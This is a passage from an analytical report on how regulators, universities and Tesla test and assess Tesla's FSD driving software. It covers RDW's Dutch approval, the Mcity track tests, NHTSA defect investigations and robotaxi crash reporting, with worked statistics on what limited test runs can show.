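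Tesla could run a falsification search in its simulator by varying the cyclist's speed and the van's position, then test the worst cases on a track with a dummy. The dashboard includes videos of collision avoidance on a closed track but doesn't give the number of attempts or failures, so viewers can't tell how often FSD avoided a collision in tests that weren't shown.

### Judging the driver and the software together

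Tesla would object to much of this criticism. A driver always supervises FSD, and the car monitors the driver and issues warnings. Tesla argues that judging FSD only by how well it performs manoeuvres would be "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design". On this view, an error that the driver corrects shows that the combined system of driver and car works.

This is a good argument about whether people should be allowed to use supervised FSD. A regulator cares about crashes, and a driver with imperfect software may have fewer than a driver without it. So collision rates for the driver and software together are the right measure, as long as the comparison is fair.

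But supervision doesn't work equally well with every version. Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of these errors, which leaves one crash per million miles. If an update makes the errors five times rarer, the driver may get used to the car driving well and catch only 90%. The crash rate would then double to one per 500,000 miles, although the software has improved.

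The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, has also raised concerns about systems that allow hands-off driving and start manoeuvres themselves. ETSC told RDW in *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* that the claimed safety benefit is hard to reconcile with current evidence. Tesla's European customer figures, published after RDW's decision, address part of this objection, but outsiders still can't separate the software's errors from the driver's ability to catch them.

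### What Tesla has not disclosed

Intervention rates by software version would help separate them. Tesla cites falling disengagement rates as evidence that FSD is improving and refers readers to its fourth study, which contains only the fatigue data. A useful table would list, for each version, the miles driven on each type of road and the number of interventions that prevented danger rather than, say, a wrong turn.

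Tesla hasn't published its criteria for releasing an update or measurements of its simulator's accuracy. Elluswamy described a database of old failures, but didn't say how many it contains or whether a new version has to handle all of them correctly. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether Tesla's tests would stop an update that fixed 50 old failures but introduced two worse ones.

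The largest gap is that Tesla hasn't published how it tests the driverless version, how often that version makes errors like those behind the 2,267 failed tests, or what results it requires before it removes the supervisor. Elluswamy said the same neural networks power the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, but all the FSD driving in the dashboard had a human supervisor. If a robotaxi made these errors, nobody in the car could correct them. Some would only put it in a bus lane, but others might lead to a collision.

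## Track and road tests by regulators and universities

Outsiders who test FSD can put something in the car's way and record what it does, but they can't read the network's internal values, fix its random seed or restart it halfway through a manoeuvre. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, reports more than 1,000 test runs of its own but gives few details about them. A University of Michigan team tested ten cases and explained how it chose and ran them.

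### How RDW assessed FSD

RDW and Tesla began a joint test programme about 18 months before RDW approved FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. The approved software was version 2026.3.6, according to The Next Web (2026). In June, after the Dutch infrastructure minister had answered for the decision in parliament, RDW described its work in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

RDW spent more than 3,000 hours testing with its own equipment on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. Tesla reports 4,500 track scenario executions, separate from RDW's 1,000 runs. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD. Most of that distance must come from driving outside RDW's own tests, presumably by Tesla's test cars, because covering it in 3,000 hours would require an average speed of 600 km/h.

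RDW compared FSD test cars with recent Teslas that meet European safety rules but don't have FSD. It checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts "independently reviewed" the statistical analysis. Alvarez says the experts re-ran the analysis, which is a stronger claim than RDW's.

Two RDW officials outlined the general process for systems that need exemptions in Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), *ADAS L2 developments*, a slide presentation on the European Commission's document server. It has five steps:

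1. RDW compares the technology with the current regulation.
2. It defines the exemptions that the technology needs.
3. It assesses the manufacturer's data, studies and test reports.
4. It verifies that evidence by checking the simulation tool and by testing on a track and on public roads.
5. It decides whether to grant the approval with the exemptions.

RDW also audits the manufacturer's safety management. The check of the simulation tool matters because none of Tesla's public studies uses simulation. If RDW followed all five steps for FSD, it has seen evidence about Tesla's simulator that outsiders have not seen, but it has not published any measurement of the simulator's error.

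Gouweleeuw and Mostert also acknowledge that traditional tests work poorly for end-to-end systems, partly because the results are hard to repeat. One clean run can easily miss an occasional failure, so their process adds road driving and statistical evidence to the track tests.

### What RDW disclosed and what it withheld

RDW has not listed its scenarios, its pass criteria or the number of runs that FSD failed. It says it can't always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval. It also says its tests followed European regulations, which are public, but this doesn't show how it tested the functions that needed exemptions.

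Without those details, we can't estimate a failure rate from the 1,000 runs. If FSD had passed all of them and they had been a random sample of European driving, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3% per run. But RDW may have repeated 50 scenarios 20 times each, and it may have chosen easy or hard ones.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) had asked for much of this information a few days after the approval, in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). RDW's explanation in June covers some of the nine questions but does not reply to them point by point.

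| ETSC's question in April | RDW's explanation in June |
|---|---|
| What evidence shows a benefit beyond that of mandatory crash-avoidance systems? | Describes a comparison with Teslas without FSD, but gives no results |
| Did RDW test FSD in other EU countries? | Mentions data from cars driven in Europe, but names no countries |
| Did it test FSD at night? | Mentions extreme weather and busy traffic, but not darkness |
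| How well does the driver monitoring work, for instance if the driver is holding a phone? | Calls the monitoring continuous and strict, but gives no error rates |
| How did RDW assess over-reliance after weeks or months of use? | No specific answer |
| Did RDW consider US investigations into FSD? | No specific answer |
| How does RDW monitor FSD after approval? | Requires monthly reports instead of annual ones |

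RDW also softened its main safety claim. In April it called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict driver monitoring, but in June it called FSD "at least as safe as" them. The June wording is closer to the legal test for an exemption, which requires at least equivalent safety. Neither claim follows directly from the comparison RDW described between Teslas with and without FSD, because it doesn't show how FSD compares with the hands-free systems that BMW and Ford already sell in Europe.

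The early road results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands by mid-June "without any relevant incidents". RDW didn't define "relevant". Manually driven Teslas would have about 12 collisions over that distance, based on Tesla's European customer figures, so zero collisions would be impressive. But Alvarez notes that Tesla had recently reported three collisions in 7 million kilometres of Dutch driving away from highways, so RDW was probably not counting every collision.

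### Twelve national approvals and no EU vote

Eleven countries have recognised the Dutch approval: Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, Czechia, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland and Italy. Not all of them ran their own tests. The Danish road authority, for example, based its decision on a review of the technical documentation, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘FSD’ approved in Denmark, 4th European country in 2 months*.

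Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), published more of its reasoning than most regulators do. Five months before approving FSD, it said its overall view was positive and that FSD often makes safer decisions than a human driver. It was less sure that a driver could correct a sudden mistake by the system. A driver whose hands are off the wheel first has to grasp it, possibly while the system is turning it. If that takes half a second, a car at 100 km/h travels another 14 metres. Traficom also questioned how FSD would overtake on two-way roads where bends and hills block the view. Testers could study both concerns on a track, although the first would need human participants.

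According to ETSC (2026), the Danish motoring association FDM found that FSD made a serious error in FDM's own road test. In *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote*, Cook mentions Belgian tests in which FSD drove too fast through 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists illegally, but does not identify the testers or describe their method. Records of speeding tests also have to include the FSD settings, because the driver could set FSD to exceed the limit.

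That setting, the speed offset, became the main dispute in Europe. It originally let drivers choose a speed up to 50% above the detected limit. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) urged the Commission and member states to reject it along with another speed-related function. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that RDW approved a maximum of 10% on 3 November, after Tesla reached a compromise with Germany, and that the offset now resets to zero whenever the car starts.

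On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the change lowers the highest speed the offset allows from 75 to 55 km/h. With the half-second reaction and 6 m/s² braking used in earlier examples, the stopping distance falls from about 47 metres to 27. A test report therefore has to state both the offset and the software version, or readers cannot tell whether the result still applies.

The EU committee discussed the Dutch application three times without voting, according to unwire.hk's *意大利成歐盟第 12 國放行 Tesla 輔助駕駛 德法西仍未批* (2026). The committee's agenda for 15 December allows half an hour for the subject, "with possible vote". On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) also described a vote at the 15 December meeting as only possible.

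According to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), the twelve countries that allow FSD have 28.6% of the EU's population. Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries with 62.4% of the population, short of the required 15 countries and 65%. Germany supports EU approval. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that France has said it won't authorise the system as it stands, but Tesla Mag found no public French position. The French transport ministry has been testing FSD on the road since 2 September.

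According to the Danish road authority, a rejection would end the Dutch approval after six months, along with every national approval based on it. So far, all of these approvals rest largely on RDW's unpublished tests.

### Ten test cases at Mcity

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested a Tesla Model 3 at Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test track. The car ran FSD version 12.5.5, an older American release. RDW warns that American and European versions are not comparable, so the result is weak evidence about the system RDW approved.

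The researchers tested the Tesla with an oncoming car turning left across its path and, separately, with a child crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The car and child were dummies on low robotic platforms that the Tesla could drive over without damaging them.

The timing is difficult because the tester can't set FSD's speed. If the dummy always started moving at the same moment, its distance from the Tesla would vary with how fast FSD was driving. Liu and colleagues fitted the Tesla with a precise satellite receiver and sent its position and speed to the system that controlled the platform. The platform adjusted its movement until the distance and relative speed matched the planned test case. The Tesla received no information from the test system and had to detect the dummy with its cameras.

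FSD drove at 8.94 m/s (20 mph) on the test road, and the researchers designed the cases around that speed. They graded each case by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, compared with human drivers in recorded traffic. For cut-ins, their example of the method, they took 11,701 examples from a public dataset. High-risk cases required braking that only the hardest-braking 1% of drivers had used. Medium-risk cases covered the next 9%, and low-risk cases the next 70%. They left out trivial cases. They also left out cases that required harder braking than any recorded driver had managed, so the car couldn't fail a test that was impossible by human standards.

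They then ran five cases in each situation, with at least one from each risk level, and FSD passed all ten.

The tests were hard enough that some systems would fail them. Liu and colleagues simulated the same two situations with Autoware.Universe, an open-source system that is modular rather than end-to-end. It failed 21 of 57 left-turn cases and 26 of 33 crossing cases. In one low-risk case, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away, but Autoware braked late and never harder than 2.5 m/s². The comparison with FSD is rough because Autoware drove in a simulator and the Tesla drove on a track.

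### What ten passes can show

If FSD failed a fraction p of such cases, the chance of ten passes in a row would be (1 − p)¹⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 26%, so ten passes rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. A system that failed one case in ten would still have a 35% chance of passing all ten. The rule of three, which is less accurate for so few tests, would give a limit of 30% instead of 26%. Each situation had only five cases, and five passes alone leave a possible failure rate of up to 45% for that situation.

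Even the 26% bound holds only if the ten cases were a random sample of some larger set. The researchers chose them to cover the risk levels, so the bound applies to that mix of cases, not to crossings on ordinary roads. It also applies only at about 20 mph (8.94 m/s). With the same reaction time and braking as before, a car needs 11 metres to stop from that speed and 23 metres from about 31 mph (14 m/s).

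Liu and colleagues describe the Tesla test only as a demonstration that outsiders can test a commercial car without the manufacturer's help, and it does show that.

The researchers graded and sampled the cases without using FSD's results, so the test was not a falsification search. If FSD stopped 4 metres from the dummy in one case and 0.5 metres in another, a guided search would next try something slightly harder than the second. Sampling by risk level covers the range more evenly and makes different cars' results easier to compare, but a guided search is more likely to find a failure that occurs only under a narrow set of conditions.

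The same research programme includes a second test that is closer to a search. Simulated traffic learns manoeuvres that challenge the car, and importance sampling corrects the resulting crash rate. In this test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity. It got stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle reached a particular position beside it, and its developers then fixed the fault. Ten track runs would be very unlikely to find that fault. The researchers did not run this second test on FSD.

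The choice of test cases can also change the result. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) again reports that Autoware passed 6 of 14 scenarios in simulation, but not the same six. Autoware failed 14 of 46 cut-in cases in the 2025 paper but passed all 36 in the 2026 paper. It passed all 40 cases of merging into a roundabout in the 2025 paper but failed the roundabout test in the 2026 paper, with collisions in 6.67% of runs. The software, the cases or the simulator may have changed between the two papers.

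### Emergency braking is a different test

Liu and colleagues point out that car-rating programmes such as Euro NCAP mainly assess crash protection and crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. In a typical emergency-braking test, a human or a robot drives the car towards a dummy at a fixed speed, and the testers check whether the car brakes by itself. During the test, the end-to-end system doesn't choose the speed, the lane or the moment to slow down.

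Euro NCAP's rating of the Mercedes CLA therefore provides little evidence of how well DRIVE AV drives. If emergency braking works the same way while DRIVE AV is active, the rating can show that the car has a good backup when DRIVE AV overlooks a pedestrian, but not how often the car would need it.

The two functions are also hard to separate in a test of the whole car, because a tester can see the car stop but not which program applied the brakes. If FSD ignores a dummy and emergency braking stops the car a metre short of it, the car passes the run even though FSD failed. An early, gentle stop in the speed record probably comes from the driving system, while a late, violent one may come from emergency braking. Repeating the run with emergency braking switched off would give clearer evidence, if the car allows that while the driving system is on.

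### Searching for failures on a track

Mcity already has most of the equipment for a guided search. The robotic platform can repeat a scenario, and the satellite receiver records how close the car came to the dummy. That distance can serve as the robustness value, which an optimiser would use to choose the next case.

The main limit is the number of runs. If each run takes ten minutes, including the time to return the car and the dummy to their starting positions, an eight-hour day allows 48 runs. The six SimFusion searches that used only the compute-intensive simulator ran 1,920 cut-in scenarios, which would take 40 days on the track. With tens or hundreds of runs, a tester could use Bayesian optimisation on two or three parameters, such as the dummy's walking speed and the distance at which it sets off, but an evolutionary search over ten parameters would be impractical.

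Track measurements are also less repeatable than simulated ones. In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out 20 metres ahead, four simulated runs located the crash boundary near 12.8 m/s to within about a centimetre of stopping distance. If the dummy on the track sets off a tenth of a second late, the car is 1.3 metres closer, which moves the apparent boundary by about 0.5 m/s. The tester can average repeated runs, but four repeats only halve the random error. Light and road temperature also change during the day, so the tester should mix the order of easy and hard cases. Otherwise the effect of a low sun in the late afternoon could be mistaken for that of a faster pedestrian.

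The car's speed is harder to vary than in a simulator because FSD sets it. The tester could use roads with different speed limits or change the driver's settings, but would have to measure the car's speed each time and recalculate the dummy's movement.

RDW had enough test runs for such searches. A thousand runs would cover 20 searches of 50 runs each, with one search per type of situation. RDW may have done something similar, but it has not published how it chose its test cases.

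In Europe an authority tests each software update before customers receive it, according to TechCentral.ie. Gouweleeuw and Mostert's process also covers how updates affect the exemptions. After the speed offset was lowered in November, RDW checked how the car behaved and found no undesirable effect. That was a small change, but a new driving network could fail in situations that the old one handled well.

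A tester could begin by repeating the 20 cases in which the old version came closest to a collision. If the new version fails 5% of such cases, 20 runs have a 64% chance of revealing a failure, and the tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance. The old version's worst cases may also be easy for the new one, so the tester would have to reserve some runs to search for new difficult cases.

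## Crash reports and defect investigations

Unlike a falsification search, which starts with a guess about what might go wrong, a defect investigation starts with crashes that have already happened. It can show testers a situation that a company's tests missed, or one the company found but had not yet fixed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has opened two investigations into how FSD drives. Both appear to have still been open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

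### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the first investigation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA's notice closing the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The engineering analysis covers the estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD.

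The alleged defect involves the warnings given to drivers as well as FSD's driving. Tesla's cars have a degradation detection system, software that is meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and alert the driver. Tesla introduced this system in mid-2021, when the company began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

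Tesla began to develop an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

There may be more than nine such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more recent incidents. If Tesla's published collision rates rely on the same records, they could also be too low.

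None of this shows whether Tesla had tested FSD in glare or fog before the crashes. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla to submit every relevant test and simulation by 12 August. NHTSA also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not describe the document's contents.

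### A search for late warnings

A tester can turn the finding about late warnings into a requirement. Suppose a vehicle is standing in the car's lane at a distance d(t). With reaction time r and braking rate b, the driver's stopping distance is again vr + v²/(2b), which leaves a margin of

m(t) = d(t) − [v(t)r + v(t)²/(2b)].

The first requirement is that this margin does not fall below zero before the driver receives a warning. The robustness value is the smallest margin up to the first warning, or over the whole run if there is no warning. A second requirement, that the car does not hit the vehicle, covers the driving itself.

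At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with r = 1.5 seconds and b = 6 m/s², the driver needs 120 metres to stop, so the warning has to come at least four seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. If it comes two seconds before, when the car is 60 metres away, the robustness value is −60. The driver spends the first 45 of those metres reacting and hits the vehicle at about 27 m/s.

If fog hides the vehicle until it is 80 metres away, a system that reacts in half a second can't avoid the collision just by spotting the vehicle promptly, because it needs 90 metres to stop from 30 m/s. It has to slow down beforehand or warn the driver about the fog. To meet the requirement without a warning, it would have to slow to about 21 m/s before the vehicle came into view, because the requirement allows for the driver's 1.5 seconds as well as the system's half second.

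A system could also pass by warning the driver in every light mist, so the tester needs a separate limit on false alarms. NHTSA asks Tesla for its counts of false and missed detections and for the threshold that triggers an alert. The test oracle also needs to define what counts as a warning, because a driver watching the road could easily miss a silent message on the screen. In 2024, according to the letter, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

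The letter includes questions about how far away FSD can detect objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and how long it takes to recognise each condition. A tester could use those questions to choose what to vary in a first search. The ranges here are only illustrative.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Height of the sun above the horizon | 0° to 30° |
| Angle between the sun and the direction of travel | 0° to 60° |
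| Visibility in fog, smoke or dust | 30 to 500 metres |
| Time the car takes to pass from clear air into the worst of it | 0 to 10 seconds |
| Distance to the standing vehicle when visibility drops | 50 to 300 metres |
| Speed of the car under test | 15 to 35 m/s |

The search will find the failure only if the simulator models the fog's optics correctly. In uniform fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. If visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of contrast remains, is 150 metres, a vehicle at 80 metres keeps about 20%. A simulator that applies the same amount of haze at every distance would make distant vehicles too easy to see.

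Glare is harder to simulate because it depends on the camera as well as the sun. The simulator would need to model stray light in the lens, dirt on the windscreen, the camera's exposure control and pixels that receive too much light to record detail. Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the problem of glare. If FSD uses raw sensor readings, a simulator that produces ordinary video would give it the wrong input, because the brightest areas would already be plain white.

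The tester also has to run Tesla's warning software with the driving network, since the network alone produces no alert whose timing can be measured. NHTSA asks whether photon-counting works differently across hardware versions, so a pass on one computer and camera set might not apply to another.

Whether a crash in thick fog counts as a failure depends on the operational design domain, and Tesla has described a very wide one. NHTSA's letter quotes a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claiming that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks Tesla whether these statements are accurate. If they are, testers have no reason to exclude fog from the search.

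### Red lights and oncoming lanes

NHTSA opened the second investigation on 7 October 2025. Its notice, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Forty-four of the incidents came from complaints, which remain allegations until someone checks them against the car's data. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) lists 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and four media reports as of 3 December 2025. These 80 reports may cover fewer than 80 incidents, because several can describe the same one.

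In six of the company reports, a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection against a red light and then collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely before they moved off. Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action there.

Another group of two company reports, 18 complaints and two media reports describes cars that entered oncoming lanes during or after a turn, crossed a double yellow line while driving straight, or tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs. Other reports describe cars going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a lane meant for straight traffic.

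Because FSD is a Level 2 system, NHTSA is asking whether drivers had time to intervene. The time available varies a lot between these errors. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane is 0.8 metres from the line on each side. If it moves sideways at 1 m/s, it reaches the line in 0.8 seconds, before a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time has turned the wheel. A driver has more time when the car moves off from a red light. If the car starts 2 metres behind the stop line and accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the same driver can stop it about 10 centimetres past the line, well short of the cross traffic. Where such cars still crashed, the drivers may have been distracted or may have assumed that the light had changed.

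### A search for cars that move off on red

The requirement for the red-light cases is that a car behind the stop line when its signal turns red must stay behind the line until the signal changes. Let s(t) be the distance from the front bumper to the line, negative once the car has crossed it. The robustness value is the smallest s(t) while the signal is red.

However, this value gives an optimiser little guidance, because a car waiting 2 metres from the line scores 2 whether the network is certain to hold it there or about to move it. A developer who can read the planned path could instead score how far it extends past the line. An outsider who sees only the car's movement has to look for smaller signs, such as creeping forward.

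Since some cars moved off after stopping, a search should vary what happens during the wait. A neighbouring lane might get a green arrow, the car alongside might pull away, or a gap might open in the cross traffic. The tester can also vary when each event happens, how far apart the signals are and whether the sun is behind them. These triggers are guesses, and NHTSA has not named a cause.

In its December letter, NHTSA asks what signal colour FSD perceived in each crash and whether this conflicted with its map data. A simulator would therefore have to supply the same map the car had, because a search with a corrected map would miss any failure caused by a map error.

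The signal's appearance also matters. A lamp 30 centimetres across spans less than 0.3 degrees at 60 metres, or about nine pixels in a camera with 30 pixels per degree. A world model could change the test result by tinting those pixels green.

Replay is enough to test the first moments of this failure, however. The car should stay still, so a recording of a car waiting at a red light shows what the cameras would see until the system under test moves. A developer could replay thousands of ordinary waits in open loop and flag every one in which the network plans to set off. Closed-loop simulation is needed only to find out what happens after the car moves.

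Tesla could also use the Joppa intersection to check its simulator, by reconstructing the intersection and running the FSD versions involved in the incidents. If those versions also move off on red in simulation, the simulator probably reproduces whatever triggered the failure. Tesla could then run a newer version and rearrange the signals and lanes to see whether its fix also works at similar intersections. In its notice, NHTSA does not say what Tesla changed or whether the company had tested such intersections before the incidents.

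### Why supervised crashes are a skewed sample

Supervised crashes understate how often the software makes mistakes and can misrepresent which mistakes are common. Suppose FSD makes 1,000 slow errors, such as drifting towards a kerb, and 20 sudden ones, such as swerving across the centre line. If drivers catch 99.5% of the slow errors and half of the sudden ones, 5 crashes result from slow errors and 10 from sudden ones. Without a driver, the slow errors could cause up to 1,000 crashes and the sudden ones up to 20. A developer who chose robotaxi tests from the supervised crashes would therefore concentrate on sudden errors when slow ones could cause far more crashes.

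Records of driver interventions would help correct this. California requires companies that test automated vehicles under its permits to report their mileage and each time a safety driver took over because of a technology failure or another concern. According to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, these vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. The requirement applies to test permits, so it does not produce the same data for customers who use a Level 2 system.

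Drivers also cause some crashes themselves, and it can be hard to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. In June, a Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that its driver also said he had been using driver assistance.

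A driver's account of a crash is weak evidence on its own. In December, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas over sudden unintended acceleration. It concluded that the likely cause was driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal (Teslarati, *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*). The petition did not concern FSD, but a driver could make the same mistake while using it.

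The rule for attributing a crash to FSD also affects the count. NHTSA's visibility investigation includes crashes if FSD was engaged at any time in the preceding 15 seconds, while Tesla's collision study uses five seconds. If a driver disengages FSD ten seconds before a crash, only NHTSA counts it. The longer window includes more crashes that began while FSD was driving, but also more that the driver alone caused.

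Some crashes may be missing from the statistics. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia involving Ford cars with partial automation. The safety issues listed in NTSB (2026) include the lack of federal requirements for data recording and manufacturers' inadequate awareness of such crashes. Tesla may therefore not be the only manufacturer with incomplete crash records.

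### What companies have to report

Much of this evidence reached NHTSA through its Standing General Order, a crash-reporting rule from 2021. Carmakers must report crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems within five days of being notified, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’*. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 seven months later, but NHTSA's notice does not include the date Tesla learned of it, so the gap alone does not show that Tesla broke the rule.

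NHTSA publishes crash reports for Level 2 systems separately from those for automated driving systems such as robotaxis. Each report can include a written account of what happened, but a company can ask NHTSA to withhold that account as confidential business information. Autoblog's *Tesla Robotaxi Faces Fresh Safety Concerns After 5 New Crashes* notes that Tesla withheld its accounts of robotaxi crashes, while Waymo and Zoox often provided more detail.

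Tesla changed course in May 2026 and released accounts of all 17 robotaxi crashes it had recorded by then. In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin had trouble moving forward, so the safety monitor asked for remote help. A remote operator took over, drove up the kerb and hit a metal fence. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) describes a similar sequence in January 2026. Without the accounts, both crashes would have looked like steering errors by the network. In the first case, the network's actual failure was getting stuck. In July 2026, Tesla reported another crash that appears in NHTSA's data as a remote-operator collision, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

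### Robotaxi crashes without a crash rate

By late November 2026, the public data contained 43 Tesla robotaxi crash reports, up from 22 in July, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph. The highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*.

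Four of the 43 involved the Cybercab. In two, another vehicle hit a stopped Cybercab. In the third, a Cybercab drove into a water-filled pothole in a car park, and in the fourth, one drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb. A simulator could recreate the last two without any other traffic, but a test oracle that checks only for collisions with people and vehicles would pass both. The oracle would also need to check that the car stays on surfaces it can safely drive on.

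Four more Cybercab crashes appear in the Level 2 data because those cars had steering wheels and test drivers. One happened at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia, and two others caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld the written accounts of all four, so outsiders can't tell what the software did in the only Cybercab crash at highway speed.

The number of reports can't be converted into a crash rate without the mileage for the same period. Fortune (2026) estimated one crash per 57,000 miles from the first 14 reports and roughly 800,000 miles of driving. Comparing that with human crash statistics would be unfair, because few drivers report minor contact such as touching a kerb at walking pace.

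Tesla's later mileage figures do not cover the same trips or period as the crash reports either. AutoGuide reports that Tesla claimed no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. That mileage excludes trips with a safety monitor, while the 43 reports include them and go back to 2025, so dividing the miles by the reports, which gives one crash per 72,000 miles, does not produce a valid crash rate.

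The increase in reports doesn't show that the robotaxis became less safe. In July, Tesla claimed only 380,000 unsupervised miles with no "notable" incidents, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. If Tesla counted those miles and the 3.11 million total in the same way, its cars drove most of the 3.11 million miles after the July claim, so more crashes would be unsurprising.

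By the rule of three, 3.11 million miles without an injury would rule out rates above about one injury per million miles. The count of zero injuries needs checking, though, because The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a robotaxi that hit a pothole in Dallas in September at about 29 mph, after which one of its riders claimed to have sought medical care. Tesla may have excluded the trip because a monitor was on board, or may not have accepted the claim as an injury.

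### The Cybercab and school zones

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so NHTSA is asking how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The headline of Condon's *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (2026) describes the regulators as "unconvinced", but NHTSA reaches no conclusion in its notice. The inquiry concerns certification, so its result may reveal little about how well the driving network works.

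A petition about driving behavior makes the still unproven claim that the system speeds in school zones. NHTSA received the petition on 23 September and opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant it. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, no crashes and three links to video footage.

Testers can check whether the car obeys a school-zone speed limit without waiting for NHTSA's decision. The robustness value is that limit minus the car's speed, and the search can vary the time of day, the position of the sign and whether its warning lights are flashing. The simulator has to render these details accurately, because the same speed may be legal when the zone is inactive.

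### Waymo's mileage and DRIVE AV's small fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its crash results together with the driverless mileage behind them. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed than human drivers in the same areas over the same period. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The analysis is Waymo's own, but the published mileage gives outsiders a basis for checking it.

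Even so, 220 million miles is less than the roughly 270 million death-free miles needed to show that deaths are no more frequent than with human drivers. But it is enough to compare more common outcomes, such as injuries and airbag deployments.

CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software caused crashes into chains, gates and other barriers. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica. NHTSA said the child had minor injuries.

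Waymo said its car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. A tester can use those speeds to rebuild the scenario. Braking at 6 m/s², a car takes about 4.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph and another 0.6 metres to stop. The tester could then vary when the child appears and how fast the car approaches the parked SUV. Tesla has withheld its accounts of the Cybercab test crashes, so outsiders have no comparable starting point for those.

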